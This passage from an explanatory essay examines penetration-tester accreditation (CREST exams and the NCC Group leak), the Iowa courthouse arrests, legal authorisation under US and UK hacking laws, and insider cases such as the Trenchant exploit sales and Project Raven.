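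In 2022 CREST also began to require everyone who delivers an accredited service to register and sign its code of conduct. Meaker acknowledged that some people in the industry had knowingly behaved unethically, and that CREST had "little ability to enforce any sanction" before the change. A signature gives CREST a direct relationship with the tester as well as the employer. CREST also told its members in a letter that the signed codes would give buyers a meaningful way to complain when a firm or its staff deliberately broke the rules.

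CREST can also expel a firm, which would then lose business with customers who insist on membership but could go on selling tests to everybody else. Complaints also depend on somebody noticing the misconduct. A customer will probably notice if a tester crashes a payroll server, but not if he keeps a record of a flaw that he left out of the report.

### The CRT, task by task

A candidate for the CRT must first pass the Practitioner Security Analyst exam. She then books the CRT at a commercial test centre, signs the code of conduct and a promise not to reveal the questions, and brings two government-issued identity documents. According to CREST's *CRT FAQs*, she must leave her phone in a locker and work on a computer with no internet access. The computer runs Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hundreds of hacking tools. She can upload her own notes beforehand.

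The candidate has two and a half hours, plus 15 minutes to read the questions. The exam network imitates a medium-sized or large organisation's, and she proves she has broken into a machine by finding a "trophy", a short text hidden there. One of CREST's published sample questions gives the address of a machine and offers five marks for the trophy in one of its files. In harder questions, worth ten marks, candidates have to break out of a locked-down desktop, reach a server accessible only through another machine, or get past the login on a web page.

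The exam has 160 marks: 100 for infrastructure, split equally among five kinds of task, and 60 for web applications. Candidates need at least 60% in each part. Since the published rules set no minimum for each kind of task, someone with full marks in three kinds of infrastructure task and none in the other two would pass that part. A pass is therefore good evidence of broad basic skill but does not guarantee skill in any particular technique. A computer marks the answers, candidates who fail can try again after eight weeks, and the certificate lasts three years.

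Many testers instead take the OSCP, a certification from the American training company OffSec. In November 2024 OffSec changed the exam and added the OSCP+, which, unlike the original, expires after three years. The candidate works from her own computer while a supervisor watches through a webcam. She attacks three separate machines and three connected ones that imitate a company's Windows network. She then has another day to write a report detailed enough for a reader to repeat each attack.

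| | CRT | CCT Infrastructure | OSCP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on work | 2.5 hours | 3 hours | 23 hours 45 minutes |
| Written work | Short answers only | 1 hour of multiple choice, 2 hours on a written scenario | Full report within the next 24 hours |
| To pass | 60% in each half | Two thirds in each part | 70 of 100 points |
| Place | Test centre | Test centre | Anywhere, under webcam supervision |
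| Valid for | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |

The OSCP+ resembles a real engagement more closely than the CRT does, because candidates have time to follow a wrong idea for hours, give up and try something else. The CCT resembles real work in a different way, through a written scenario in which candidates assess risks and write up findings. The scenario may also cover the scope of a test and the relevant law, and CREST has human assessors mark it.

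These qualifications are partly interchangeable. A job profile from UK Government Security lists the OSCP next to CHECK Team Member as suitable for testers who do basic work alone and complex work under supervision. In *I passed the CREST CPSA*, Scharf describes obtaining the CRT without taking its exam, by combining his OSCP with a pass in CREST's entry-level exam. A buyer who sees "CRT" on a CV therefore cannot be sure which practical exam the tester took.

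### What an exam cannot observe

No patients or customers depend on the machines in an exam, so a candidate who crashes one loses time and perhaps marks. An exam in which candidates must get into as many machines as possible does little to discourage the kind of straying that led consultants to interrupt a gas utility's supply. CREST's *TOP TIPS* (2024) for the CCT acknowledges that the practical tests skill "albeit in an artificial environment and within specified time constraints".

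A good tester working on a live system sometimes has to stop before exploiting a flaw. She may find one that would give her control of a hospital's database, but only report it because the exploit might corrupt patients' records. She would earn no trophy for that decision in the CRT. Examiners can use the CCT's written scenario to ask what she would do, but people do not always act as they say they would on paper, particularly late on the last day of a job.

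Exams without internet access test candidates without the AI models that most people reach over the internet, and OffSec bans AI chatbots from its exam. These restrictions help show what a candidate knows, but they reveal less about whether she can supervise a model that writes exploits faster than she can read them. CREST launched an AI Charter in June 2026, and NCC Group (2026), a large British testing firm, reports that the charter's nine principles include human oversight. Firms sign the charter, so a signature is no evidence about an individual tester's judgement.

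An exam also does not test a candidate's honesty outside the exam room. An identity check makes it harder for someone more skilled to sit the exam in the candidate's place, and a signed code of conduct lets CREST act against anyone who breaks it, but a dishonest candidate can pass the check and sign the code. Some candidates apparently broke their promise to keep the exam questions confidential.

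### The 2020 leak

In August 2020 somebody posted several hundred files on GitHub and Dropbox, many bearing NCC Group's name. They included step-by-step advice on passing CREST's exams and multiple-choice questions with answers, according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*. CREST suspended its two CCT exams for up to a month while it reviewed them, The Register's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020) reported.

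The Register's *CREST president Ian Glover to retire after 13 years* (2021) reports a more serious allegation from numerous former NCC Group employees, who described a culture at the firm in which candidates got to see marked exam papers. If that was true, the exam partly tested those candidates' memory instead of their skill.

CREST appointed an investigator from outside the security industry, and the NCSC took part in the inquiry. Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* reported that the investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence and that 25 of about 400 files contained material of concern, including notes that candidates had written from memory after sitting exams. Nobody established who had posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal*.

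In August 2021 CREST concluded that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code and their confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. It held the company "vicariously responsible" as their employer, but found no evidence that any candidate gained an unfair advantage or that the company knew about or approved the breaches. NCC Group (2021) accepted the findings and welcomed CREST's reforms.

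The finding about unfair advantage rests partly on a comparison of pass rates, which is weak evidence. The Register's *Slap on wrist for NCC Group over CREST exam-cheating scandal* (2021) reports that NCC Group's candidates did not pass more often than its competitors'. But the firm entered far more candidates than most others. If five out of 200 candidates had passed only because they had seen the questions, the firm's pass rate would have risen by 2.5 percentage points, which is easy to miss when firms differ in size and in their candidates' ability. The comparison would also miss cheating that was equally common at other firms.

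Outsiders cannot easily check the inquiry's reasoning because CREST did not publish the investigator's full report. CREST said the report contained information obtained in confidence and that its complaints rules kept the document confidential, according to The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021). Confidentiality probably helped persuade employees to talk, but it meant readers had to rely on a summary by the organisation whose exams were in question.

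CREST decided that the breaches did not meet its threshold for expulsion and imposed new security and process requirements on NCC Group instead. CREST's member firms elect its executive, and a panel drawn from that executive made the recommendations. CREST's British chair at the time, a director at NCC Group, stayed out of the investigation. An anonymous professional told The Register that he could not imagine CREST expelling one of its biggest backers. CREST's president, Ian Glover, replied to such suspicions by pointing out to Muncaster that all members paid the same fee, whatever their size.

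That only partly addresses the worry, since a large firm also buys many exams and lends CREST prestige. Still, the penalty was defensible based on the published findings, because the breaches were at least six years old when the leak came to light and expulsion would have punished hundreds of employees who had no part in them.

CREST revised the affected exams. It accepted that its confidentiality agreements had caused some confusion about how candidates could prepare, and agreed to rewrite them. It also promised clearer guidance on training and began asking firms for declarations about their training material. These changes make the rules easier to follow and enforce, but they do not stop a candidate from writing down questions at home.

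### Does certification predict good work?

Very little research has been published on whether certified penetration testers perform better than uncertified ones. CREST can count how many candidates pass, but a pass rate does not show who later misses a serious flaw or damages a client's network.

Comparing the performance of certified and uncertified testers would be difficult. Clients keep test reports secret and usually don't know which flaws a tester missed. Certified testers also tend to work for larger firms with better supervision, so a simple comparison would partly measure differences between firms. A fair experiment would give certified and uncertified testers with similar experience the same realistic network, hide a known set of flaws in it, and record both what they found and what they broke, though it would not test their honesty.

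A practical exam is a type of work-sample test, in which candidates perform part of the job. In a 2005 meta-analysis of research on other occupations, Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Lynn McFarland estimated the correlation between such tests and job performance at about 0.33. Test scores would therefore account for roughly 11% (0.33 squared) of the variance in performance. Practical exams for penetration testers may predict performance better or worse than this, but they are unlikely to be useless or to predict it closely.

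Warwick CIM's *Professionalisation and Inclusion*, which draws on a university survey of British security workers, found five comments broadly in favour of chartered status and five that were negative or mixed. One respondent particularly wanted it for penetration testing, because that work requires so much trust. Another complained that employers choose people who have taken a week-long course over those with proven experience. These ten comments illustrate the disagreement but are not enough to settle it.

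### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore has required a licence under its Cybersecurity Act since April 2022 for anyone who sells penetration testing there, including self-employed individuals and foreign firms that serve the Singapore market. Selling tests without one can lead to a fine of up to S$50,000, up to two years in prison, or both. A company's in-house testers do not need a licence.

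Singapore's licensing officer has to consider whether the applicant is "fit and proper". For a company, this test applies to its officers, such as directors. The licensing officer can consider convictions for fraud or dishonesty, evidence of dishonest dealings, bankruptcy and the loss of an earlier licence. Singapore sets no technical exam, so its licence is almost the reverse of a CRT. It is some evidence that the people in charge are honest, but hardly any that the staff are competent.

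The test also does not cover every tester who works on a client's systems. A draft of the law would have required licences for individual practitioners too, but the government dropped this after a public consultation. A director with a clean record can hire a skilled tester with a bad one, and it is up to the director to find out about that record.

Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, authorities select important financial institutions, such as banks and insurers, that must undergo a simulated attack on their live systems, normally at least every three years. The testers must be of "the highest suitability and reputability" and have proven expertise. They also need an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of the test, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

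DORA does not require an exam either, since testers can be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. Detailed rules the European Commission adopted in 2025 put more weight on experience. An outside testing team normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two other members with two years each, and references from five earlier assignments.

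References are useful because earlier clients, unlike an examiner, have seen the team work on real systems. Insurance can compensate the bank if a dishonest tester sells a flaw, though it cannot prevent the sale, and an insurer has a financial reason to ask how the firm selects its staff. Neither is much use to someone just starting out.

### Higher standards and closed doors

The case for accreditation is strongest where clients cannot judge the work. A small local authority cannot tell whether a cheap test missed something, and without a minimum standard it may choose the lowest price. The UK government argued that chartered titles would make qualified people much easier for employers to identify. CHECK also gives firms a reason to maintain standards after the exam, because the NCSC can read their reports.

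Critics object that the same requirements keep capable people out. Many good hackers are self-taught and have a public record of finding flaws and reporting them responsibly, which is arguably better evidence than an exam result. Under the current rules, they still need a recognised exam and an employer's recommendation for the title, a sponsor for the clearance, and a place at a CHECK firm. Preparing for the exam also costs money. In iTnews' *Certifying Australia's best pen testers*, an older report on similar exams, one tester estimated that preparation could take two or three weeks, a substantial loss of income for a small consultancy.

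Sociologists call this social closure, where a group protects its opportunities by controlling who may join. Warwick CIM points out that professions can justify closure when it protects the public, as in medicine, but that people with money and contacts get in more easily. It cites a labour market survey in which the share of senior security staff from ethnic minorities fell from 15% in 2021 to 8% in 2025. Professional titles probably explain little of that fall, since the Council recognised its first chartered professionals only in October 2023 and few people held the titles by 2025.

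I think the objection is right about individual exams but less convincing about CHECK as a whole. A self-taught tester with a strong record has already shown most of what the CRT measures, so a scheme could accept that record instead and lose little. But the record does not show how she behaves inside a government department's network with access to other people's benefit claims, so it is reasonable to ask for a clearance and a supervisor.

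## Permission to attack a particular system: the Iowa courthouse arrests

Even an accredited tester may attack a system only with permission from someone who has authority over it. In 2019, two American testers went to jail partly because public officials disagreed about who had that authority over a courthouse.

The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security company Coalfire for a red team assessment, in which testers imitate a real attacker. Coalfire sent two employees, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the job covered computer systems and five buildings, and the client specifically asked them to try covert entry after hours. At one building, a state trooper found them, checked their authorisation and let them continue. The next morning, their contact at the Judicial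 Branch found their business card on his desk and emailed to congratulate them.

Shortly after midnight on September 11, 2019, they reached the Dallas County Courthouse and found a door that had not closed properly. They shut it, then reopened it by sliding a flat tool into the gap, according to DCOD's *Pentest en Iowa* (2026). The alarm went off, and they stayed to see how the police would respond.

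According to Ars Technica reports reposted by SoylentNews, the testers showed the deputies who came a letter of authorisation, known in their trade as a "get out of jail free card". A deputy phoned at least one of the state court officials named in it, who confirmed it was genuine. The deputies were satisfied fairly quickly and told the men they were free to go, but the two stayed for a while to tell stories about their work.

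Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived, said the courthouse was under his jurisdiction and that he had not authorised any break-in, and had both men arrested. Prosecutors charged them with third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools, and a court set bond at $50,000 each. De Mercurio and Wynn say they faced up to seven years in prison. They also accuse the sheriff of not telling the magistrate that the state had hired them, and say she later attested that she would probably have released them if she had known.

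Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespassing in October, according to Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security*. Coalfire (2020) announced on January 30, 2020 that the county attorney had dismissed the trespassing charges.

The testers sued the county and Leonard for wrongful arrest and defamation. They settled for $600,000 on January 21, 2026, more than six years after the arrest, according to their lawyer, who adds that the terms are not confidential (Diaz (2026), *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). De Mercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but a settlement is not a court finding, and the criminal case never reached trial.

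### What the state had allowed, and whether it could

Officials disagreed about what the contract permitted. One document allowed the testers to "perform lock-picking activities to attempt to gain access to locked areas". It also included the instruction to "talk your way into areas" and limited how they could bypass physical barriers. After the arrests, the Judicial Branch said it had hired Coalfire to look for weaknesses in its electronic records and that the agreement "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*.

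That statement is hard to reconcile with written permission to pick locks. Perhaps the officials imagined a tester who talks his way past reception in the afternoon and then picks the lock of a records room. The wording covers this, but it also covers what De Mercurio and Wynn did. If their contact did congratulate them on getting into another building, they had good reason to think the client interpreted the wording as they did.

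The sheriff disputed the Judicial Branch's authority to permit a midnight break-in at a county courthouse, even if it had clearly agreed to one. The state's court administrators had an obvious right to let someone test their own records, but the building belonged to the county, which nobody had asked. Diaz calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch.

According to Diaz, the client, the Judicial Branch, didn't want the police told about the test because it wanted the test to be realistic. Red teams usually handle this by telling one or two senior people in each affected organisation, who keep the test secret but can step in if something goes wrong. One such person in Dallas County could have prevented the arrests without the deputies on duty knowing about the test in advance.

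A background check or an exam would not have helped. De Mercurio and Wynn were who they said they were, and nobody has suggested that they meant to steal anything. The deputies established their identity and their employer's instructions within minutes, but they couldn't settle a dispute between two branches of government at one in the morning.

De Mercurio and Wynn say that Iowa later passed restrictions that sharply limit this kind of testing. If so, the state responded to unclear permission by making permission harder to get, when clearer contracts would have dealt with the problem with less harm to security.

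### What a written authorisation contains

Testers and clients usually put the terms of a test in a document called the rules of engagement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2008 guide to security testing includes a template with headings for the schedule, the target systems, the methods, communication and signatures.

The document first has to identify the target. "The company's network" is too vague, because companies forget what they own and sometimes list addresses that now belong to someone else. A careful authorisation lists internet addresses, domain names and, for physical tests, street addresses. It also lists anything within those limits that the tester must leave alone, such as a server that controls medical equipment.

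It then sets out which methods the client excludes. Many clients forbid testers to flood a server with traffic or change live data, and some forbid tricking employees into giving away passwords. In Iowa, one more sentence saying whether the testers could force or pick an outside door at night would have prevented most of the argument about scope.

Dates and hours matter because a tester who carries on after the agreed period looks like an intruder, and by then an internet address the client was renting may have passed to another customer. The document also needs emergency contacts who will answer the phone at night, can confirm the test and have the power to stop it. The Iowa letter did this well, since a deputy reached someone who vouched for the men.

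Calling a number given in the letter is a weak check, though, because a burglar could forge a letter and list an accomplice's number. It is safer to look up the organisation's number independently, and an AI company that let users upload such letters would have to do something similar.

Finally, somebody has to sign, and that person needs authority over everything on the list. A head of IT can usually approve tests of her company's own servers, but not of the landlord's doors or a supplier's database, however senior she is.

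### When a supplier owns part of the target

Suppose a chain of clinics hires a tester to attack its online booking system. The website runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the clinics rent from Amazon Web Services. A software company sends the appointment reminders from a database it also uses for 40 other customers. The clinics' director signs a letter permitting two weeks of tests on "the booking system".

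The letter covers the website and whatever the clinics have installed on the virtual machine. Amazon can also limit the testing because it owns the physical computer. Its published policy lets customers test many of the services they rent without asking first, but it prohibits breaking out of the virtual machine into Amazon's own systems or another customer's, as well as some methods, such as flooding.

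On the third day the tester gets into the website and finds a settings file containing the password for the reminder database. Her permission covers reading the file, which is on the clinics' machine, but she can't log in to the database unless the software company has agreed. The clinics may control their own patients' records there, but they can't authorize her to enter a system that also holds the records of 40 other customers.

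The tester should record that the password was exposed, tell her contact and stop. The clinics can then ask the software company for written consent, or for a copy of the database filled with invented patients. A real attacker would log in, so the report will understate what an attacker could do. The tester has to accept that, because the other 40 customers never agreed to take part.

The trouble arose because the director took "system" to mean everything patients use to book an appointment, which included machines belonging to three companies.

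### Why American law turns on permission

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of exceeding authorised access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own login to look up a licence plate in a police database for a man who had offered him about $5,000. His department allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database whatever his reason. Under the ruling, people exceed authorised access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them.

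Motive therefore matters little under this part of the Act. A tester who has a client's permission to use its customer database might not violate it by searching for data to sell, though the sale could well break other laws and her contract. An outsider who enters the same database to warn the client has no permission and may be committing a crime. Separate provisions punish unauthorised damage, so a tester with permission to enter a system should not assume that she may also crash it.

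The Court left open whether only technical barriers, such as a password, can put an area off limits, or whether contracts and policies can as well. If the rules of engagement in a client's letter exclude a server that has no password, a tester who enters it has broken her contract, but it is less clear that she has committed a federal crime.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. It does not cover someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner. The policy does not require a credential or an employer, so it can cover a self-taught student as well as a certified professional.

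However, it is only an instruction to prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it. It does not stop a company from suing a researcher, and it does not bind state and county prosecutors. It would not have helped De Mercurio and Wynn, because a county charged them under Iowa law.

### The British Act and the promised defence

Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is stricter towards well-meaning outsiders. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer do anything with intent to access programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person neither controls it nor has consent from somebody who does. Prosecutors do not have to prove damage or theft, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison.

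The knowledge requirement gives some protection to a tester who honestly believed that her client owned a server, but none to a researcher who knows she never asked for permission. Chris Anley, chief scientist at NCC Group, told MPs in February 2026 that the Act treats unauthorised access as an offence even when its purpose is defensive, according to *CSR Bill a “golden opportunity” to reform CMA* (2026) from the CyberUp Campaign, which campaigns for reform of the Act.

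MPs and peers have tried several times to add a defence. One amendment, in papers published by the UK Parliament, would have protected people who could prove their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified in the public interest. Patrick Vallance recommended a public-interest defence as the government's chief scientific adviser, an MP recalled in the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 52*. As science minister, he rejected similar amendments in early 2025, saying criminals could use them as a loophole, according to Computer Weekly's *Vallance rejects latest charge to reform UK hacking laws*.

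The government changed its position in December 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers who find and report flaws, provided they comply with certain safeguards (Computing, *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*, 2025). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, included the reform in a National Security Bill. In July that bill was still "forthcoming", according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*, so researchers still had no such defence they could use in court.

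The safeguards may be very narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing unnamed people briefed on the plans, reports that the defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. A researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a flaw, so she could not confirm that it was real. Owners often want that confirmation before they repair anything.

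The defence would also cover only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, which awards the titles that CHECK testers need. Officials estimated that there were around 300 such people, or about 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the industry. They would have to carry out the tests themselves rather than direct junior colleagues or automated tools. The plans did not address whether a scan by an AI agent, which can look for flaws without step-by-step instructions, would count as the researcher's own work. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal.

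### Should protection depend on accreditation?

A 2025 Portuguese decree protects people who look for security flaws in good faith, even without permission, if they meet certain conditions. They may act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They may not install malware or knock a service offline, and once the owner fixes the problem, they have ten days to delete any data they obtained. None of the conditions listed in Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) requires a professional title. Belgium has had a comparable law since 2023, which also applies to anyone who follows its rules, including a duty to report flaws to the national cybersecurity centre.

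The British government worries that a broad defence would give malicious hackers a cover story. An intruder caught in a hospital's network could say that he was about to report the flaw, and the police would have to gather evidence of what he intended. Accreditation is much easier to check, because an officer can look up a name on a register. Accredited researchers also have something to lose, since the professional body can take the title away from a member who behaves badly. It is also easier to widen a narrow defence later than to take back a broad one.

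Critics call the link between title and defence "pay to play". The Record's sources point out that independent researchers, academics and hobbyists, many of whom have no title, report a significant share of the world's known flaws. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, told The Record that rules of this kind would "criminalise the individual, not the act". If two people ran the same harmless scan, only the one with a title would have the defence.

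Industry groups add that countries with more generous rules have not reported difficulty prosecuting criminals. This is limited reassurance, because the Portuguese law is too recent to have been tested much and the American protection is a prosecution policy rather than a statutory defence. The loophole argument is not very strong either. Under the amendments that ministers rejected, the defendant would have had to prove the defence, which would have been difficult for an intruder who had copied patient records and told nobody.

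CyberUp proposes that courts consider whether the benefits outweighed the harm, whether the researcher took reasonable steps to limit the risks, what she intended, and whether she was competent. A professional title or a record of past reports could then serve as evidence of competence. This is a better use of accreditation than requiring it for the defence, because the court has to decide what the researcher did to someone else's computer.

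## Vetted specialists who misused what they knew

Clearances, exams and letters of permission mostly check specialists before they touch a system. Three American criminal cases involved skilled people whose identities nobody doubted and whose employers or clients trusted them. In the first, a man sold his company's exploits to a Russian broker. In the second, a group hacked for a foreign government without a licence. In the third, specialists attacked the kind of business that normally hired them for help.

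### Peter Williams and the Trenchant exploits

Peter Williams worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the US National Security Agency (NSA), from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Lawfare. He then joined Linchpin Labs, one of two small firms that the American defence contractor L3Harris bought in 2018 and merged to form Trenchant. Trenchant looks for zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about, and writes exploits for them. It sells these only to the US government and selected allies.

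Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. Williams had "super user" access, so he could see everything on it, including the exploits and the logs of other people's activity, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which the journalist Kim Zetter based largely on court papers. He copied exploits in Sydney and Washington onto a portable hard drive and moved them to a personal computer. There he removed anything that pointed to himself or his employer, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

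In April 2022 Williams opened an encrypted email account under the name John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. He signed a contract for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency for the first exploit, and he signed another for $2 million in December 2023. Some contracts also covered support, because an exploit can stop working when the software's maker fixes the flaw. In one, he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Over three years he sold eight components under contracts worth more than $4 million, of which he seems to have collected about $1.3 million.

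According to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), Williams learned that his buyer was probably passing the code on when he recognised code he had written and sold in use by a South Korean broker. He still sold at least one more tool to the Russians.

In October 2024, the month Trenchant made Williams its general manager, the FBI told the company that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant opened an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee the investigator. The inquiry found no break-in, only a former employee who had improperly gone online from an air-gapped device. In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer during a video call, and the company later dismissed him. Colleagues told the developer that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He denies stealing them and says he worked only on iPhones. Prosecutors say Williams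 stood by while a subordinate took the blame, but no court has found that Williams framed him.

The FBI meanwhile ran its own investigation. On July 2, 2025, Williams told agents that the most likely thief was an insider who had copied the code onto a phone or an external drive. Days earlier, he had delivered his last exploit for $500,000. In a second interview on August 6, agents showed him receipts for the cryptocurrency, his contracts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed.

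The Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2025) groups seven of the stolen secrets in one count and charges the summer 2025 theft separately. Williams pleaded guilty to both counts in October 2025. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

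The size of the harm is uncertain. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million, which Williams had given the FBI as his estimate for just two of the tools. The court later ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, Zero Day reports. The US Treasury says Operation Zero resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026). Outsiders cannot assess the damage to intelligence work because the court sealed the statements about it.

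### A check that was fifteen years old

Nobody disputes Williams's identity or competence. His position authorised him to handle the exploits, though not to take them home. Only his trustworthiness was in doubt, and the evidence for it was old. The Australian Signals Directorate presumably vetted him before giving him sensitive work, but that was in his early twenties, about fifteen years before he wrote to Operation Zero. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* quotes an FBI official who called his employer a "cleared defense contractor", but the department has not said in its releases what clearance Williams himself held.

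A fresh check in 2022 might not have caught him either. He told the court that he had suffered from anxiety and depression since early 2020, and his brother wrote of financial pressure, but both problems are too common for an employer to treat as signs of theft. His spending was also less revealing than that of the CIA spy Aldrich Ames. Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years of the thefts, including over $775,000 in 2024, which could plausibly explain his two luxury cars and expensive holidays. Continuous vetting of criminal and credit records would have found little until he bought a $1.5 million house in June 2025.

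Limits on copying had a much better chance of stopping Williams. If the network had blocked portable drives, or if a second person had needed to approve every export, he would have needed an accomplice or another way to get the code out. These rules are inconvenient because exploit developers have legitimate reasons to move code onto test devices. But eight thefts in three years suggest that Trenchant either allowed such copying too freely or did not examine it closely.

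Monitoring could have worked only if somebody outside Williams' control had reviewed the logs. As a super user he could read them, and as general manager he outranked most of the people who might have questioned him. The same conflict of interest undermined the internal inquiry. Trenchant could have avoided it, even without suspecting Williams, by barring everyone with access to the stolen code from overseeing the investigation.

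Williams' lawyer argued that the exploits were unclassified commercial products, which Trenchant could sell without the government's permission. That seems to conflict with the prosecution's account of exclusive sales to allied governments. But if the lawyer was right about classification, rules for handling classified files would not have covered tools that prosecutors say could have been used to break into millions of devices. An exploit's danger depends on what it can break into, so a company may have to restrict it more tightly than its classification requires.

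### Project Raven

Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke worked for US intelligence agencies or the military before hacking for the United Arab Emirates. They began at an American company whose work for the Emirati government complied with US rules, according to NDTV. They then became senior managers at DarkMatter, an Emirati company, and continued the work without the US licence they needed. Reuters exposed their unit, Project Raven, according to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*.

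At DarkMatter they helped build a "zero-click" system, which breaks into a device without its owner opening a link or file. The company used it to obtain login details for accounts at American firms, according to George Mason University's *Department of Justice imposes financial penalties and employment restrictions on individuals*.

The charges rested partly on export law. American rules treat some help with hacking as a defence service, much like training a foreign army to use a missile, and the provider needs a licence from the State Department. The State Department (2023) wrote in an order concerning one of the men that at least one of the hacking systems was a controlled defence article. Prosecutors also alleged computer fraud and the illegal use of other people's login details.

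In September 2021 the three men signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the defendants keep certain promises. The term in this case was three years. The men agreed to pay $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000 respectively, cooperate with the FBI, give up their security clearances and never hold a US clearance again. They also accepted limits on future jobs, including a ban on hacking work. The Justice Department called the agreement the first of its kind, according to SecurityWeek's *3 Former US Officials Charged in UAE Hacking Scheme*.

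The $1.685 million total equaled what the men had earned working for the Emirates, NDTV reports, so the financial penalty did little more than take back their earnings. The lasting loss of clearances and hacking jobs would be a stronger deterrent for a specialist weighing a similar offer, especially one who hoped to return to government work. It would matter much less to someone close to retirement.

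Past employers had good evidence of the men's identity and competence, and the US government had once trusted them with secrets. But they lacked authorisation for their work at DarkMatter. Prosecutors said that the American company had repeatedly warned its staff that they would need separate approval to do such work for the Emirati firm. The legal position changed when the men changed employers, even if their work stayed much the same. An old clearance file could not have shown this unless somebody had added the new job to it.

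Workplace controls would not have helped at DarkMatter. Two-person approval stops a rogue employee only if the second person objects, and both the managers and the client wanted the hacking done. Only someone outside the company could have stopped it, such as the US government, if it had learned of the new jobs and asked about the licence.

### Limits on working for foreign governments

The law at the time relied mostly on former intelligence staff to report themselves. Congress had introduced this requirement in the intelligence act for fiscal 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*. For two years after leaving certain sensitive posts, people could work for a foreign government but had to tell their old agency.

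Congress replaced this with bans in the intelligence acts for fiscal 2022 and 2023. Someone who has held a covered intelligence position may never do covered work for a "designated prohibited foreign country", such as China or Russia. The ban lasts 30 months for other foreign governments, under the U.S. Code's *Requirements for certain employment activities by former intelligence officers and employees*. Agencies can grant waivers.

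An agency decides which positions the ban covers based on how much the holder knows about sensitive sources and methods. Covered work includes indirect employment and advice on intelligence, military matters or internal security, according to the Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees*. A former official therefore cannot avoid the ban by working through a private company that a foreign government controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Government Employment by Armed Services Retirees* describes separate limits on foreign government jobs for retired members of the armed forces.

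When the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a directive to put the law into practice, it argued that foreign governments could use former employees' expertise against American interests, though some foreign work may benefit the United States, as Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712* reports.

The bans would probably have delayed a second Project Raven more than prevented it. The Emirates is not among the countries under the permanent ban, so a former official could wait two and a half years and then apply for the export licence, or ignore the requirement as the three men did. By then many of the exploits she knew would have stopped working and some of her secrets would be out of date. Her skill at finding new flaws, which is a large part of what an employer like DarkMatter pays for, would have lasted better. Enforcement is also difficult when the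 work is done abroad and both employer and employee want to hide it from Washington.

A ban on taking new jobs would not have stopped Williams, because he sold to the Russians while still working at Trenchant.

### Ransom negotiators who joined the attackers

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files, often steal copies, and demand money. Victims may hire incident responders to remove the intruders and restore systems, and a negotiator to bargain over the ransom. According to CyberScoop, Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security company Sygnia, and Kevin Martin was a ransomware negotiator at DigitalMint. Martin's colleague Angelo Martino was also a negotiator.

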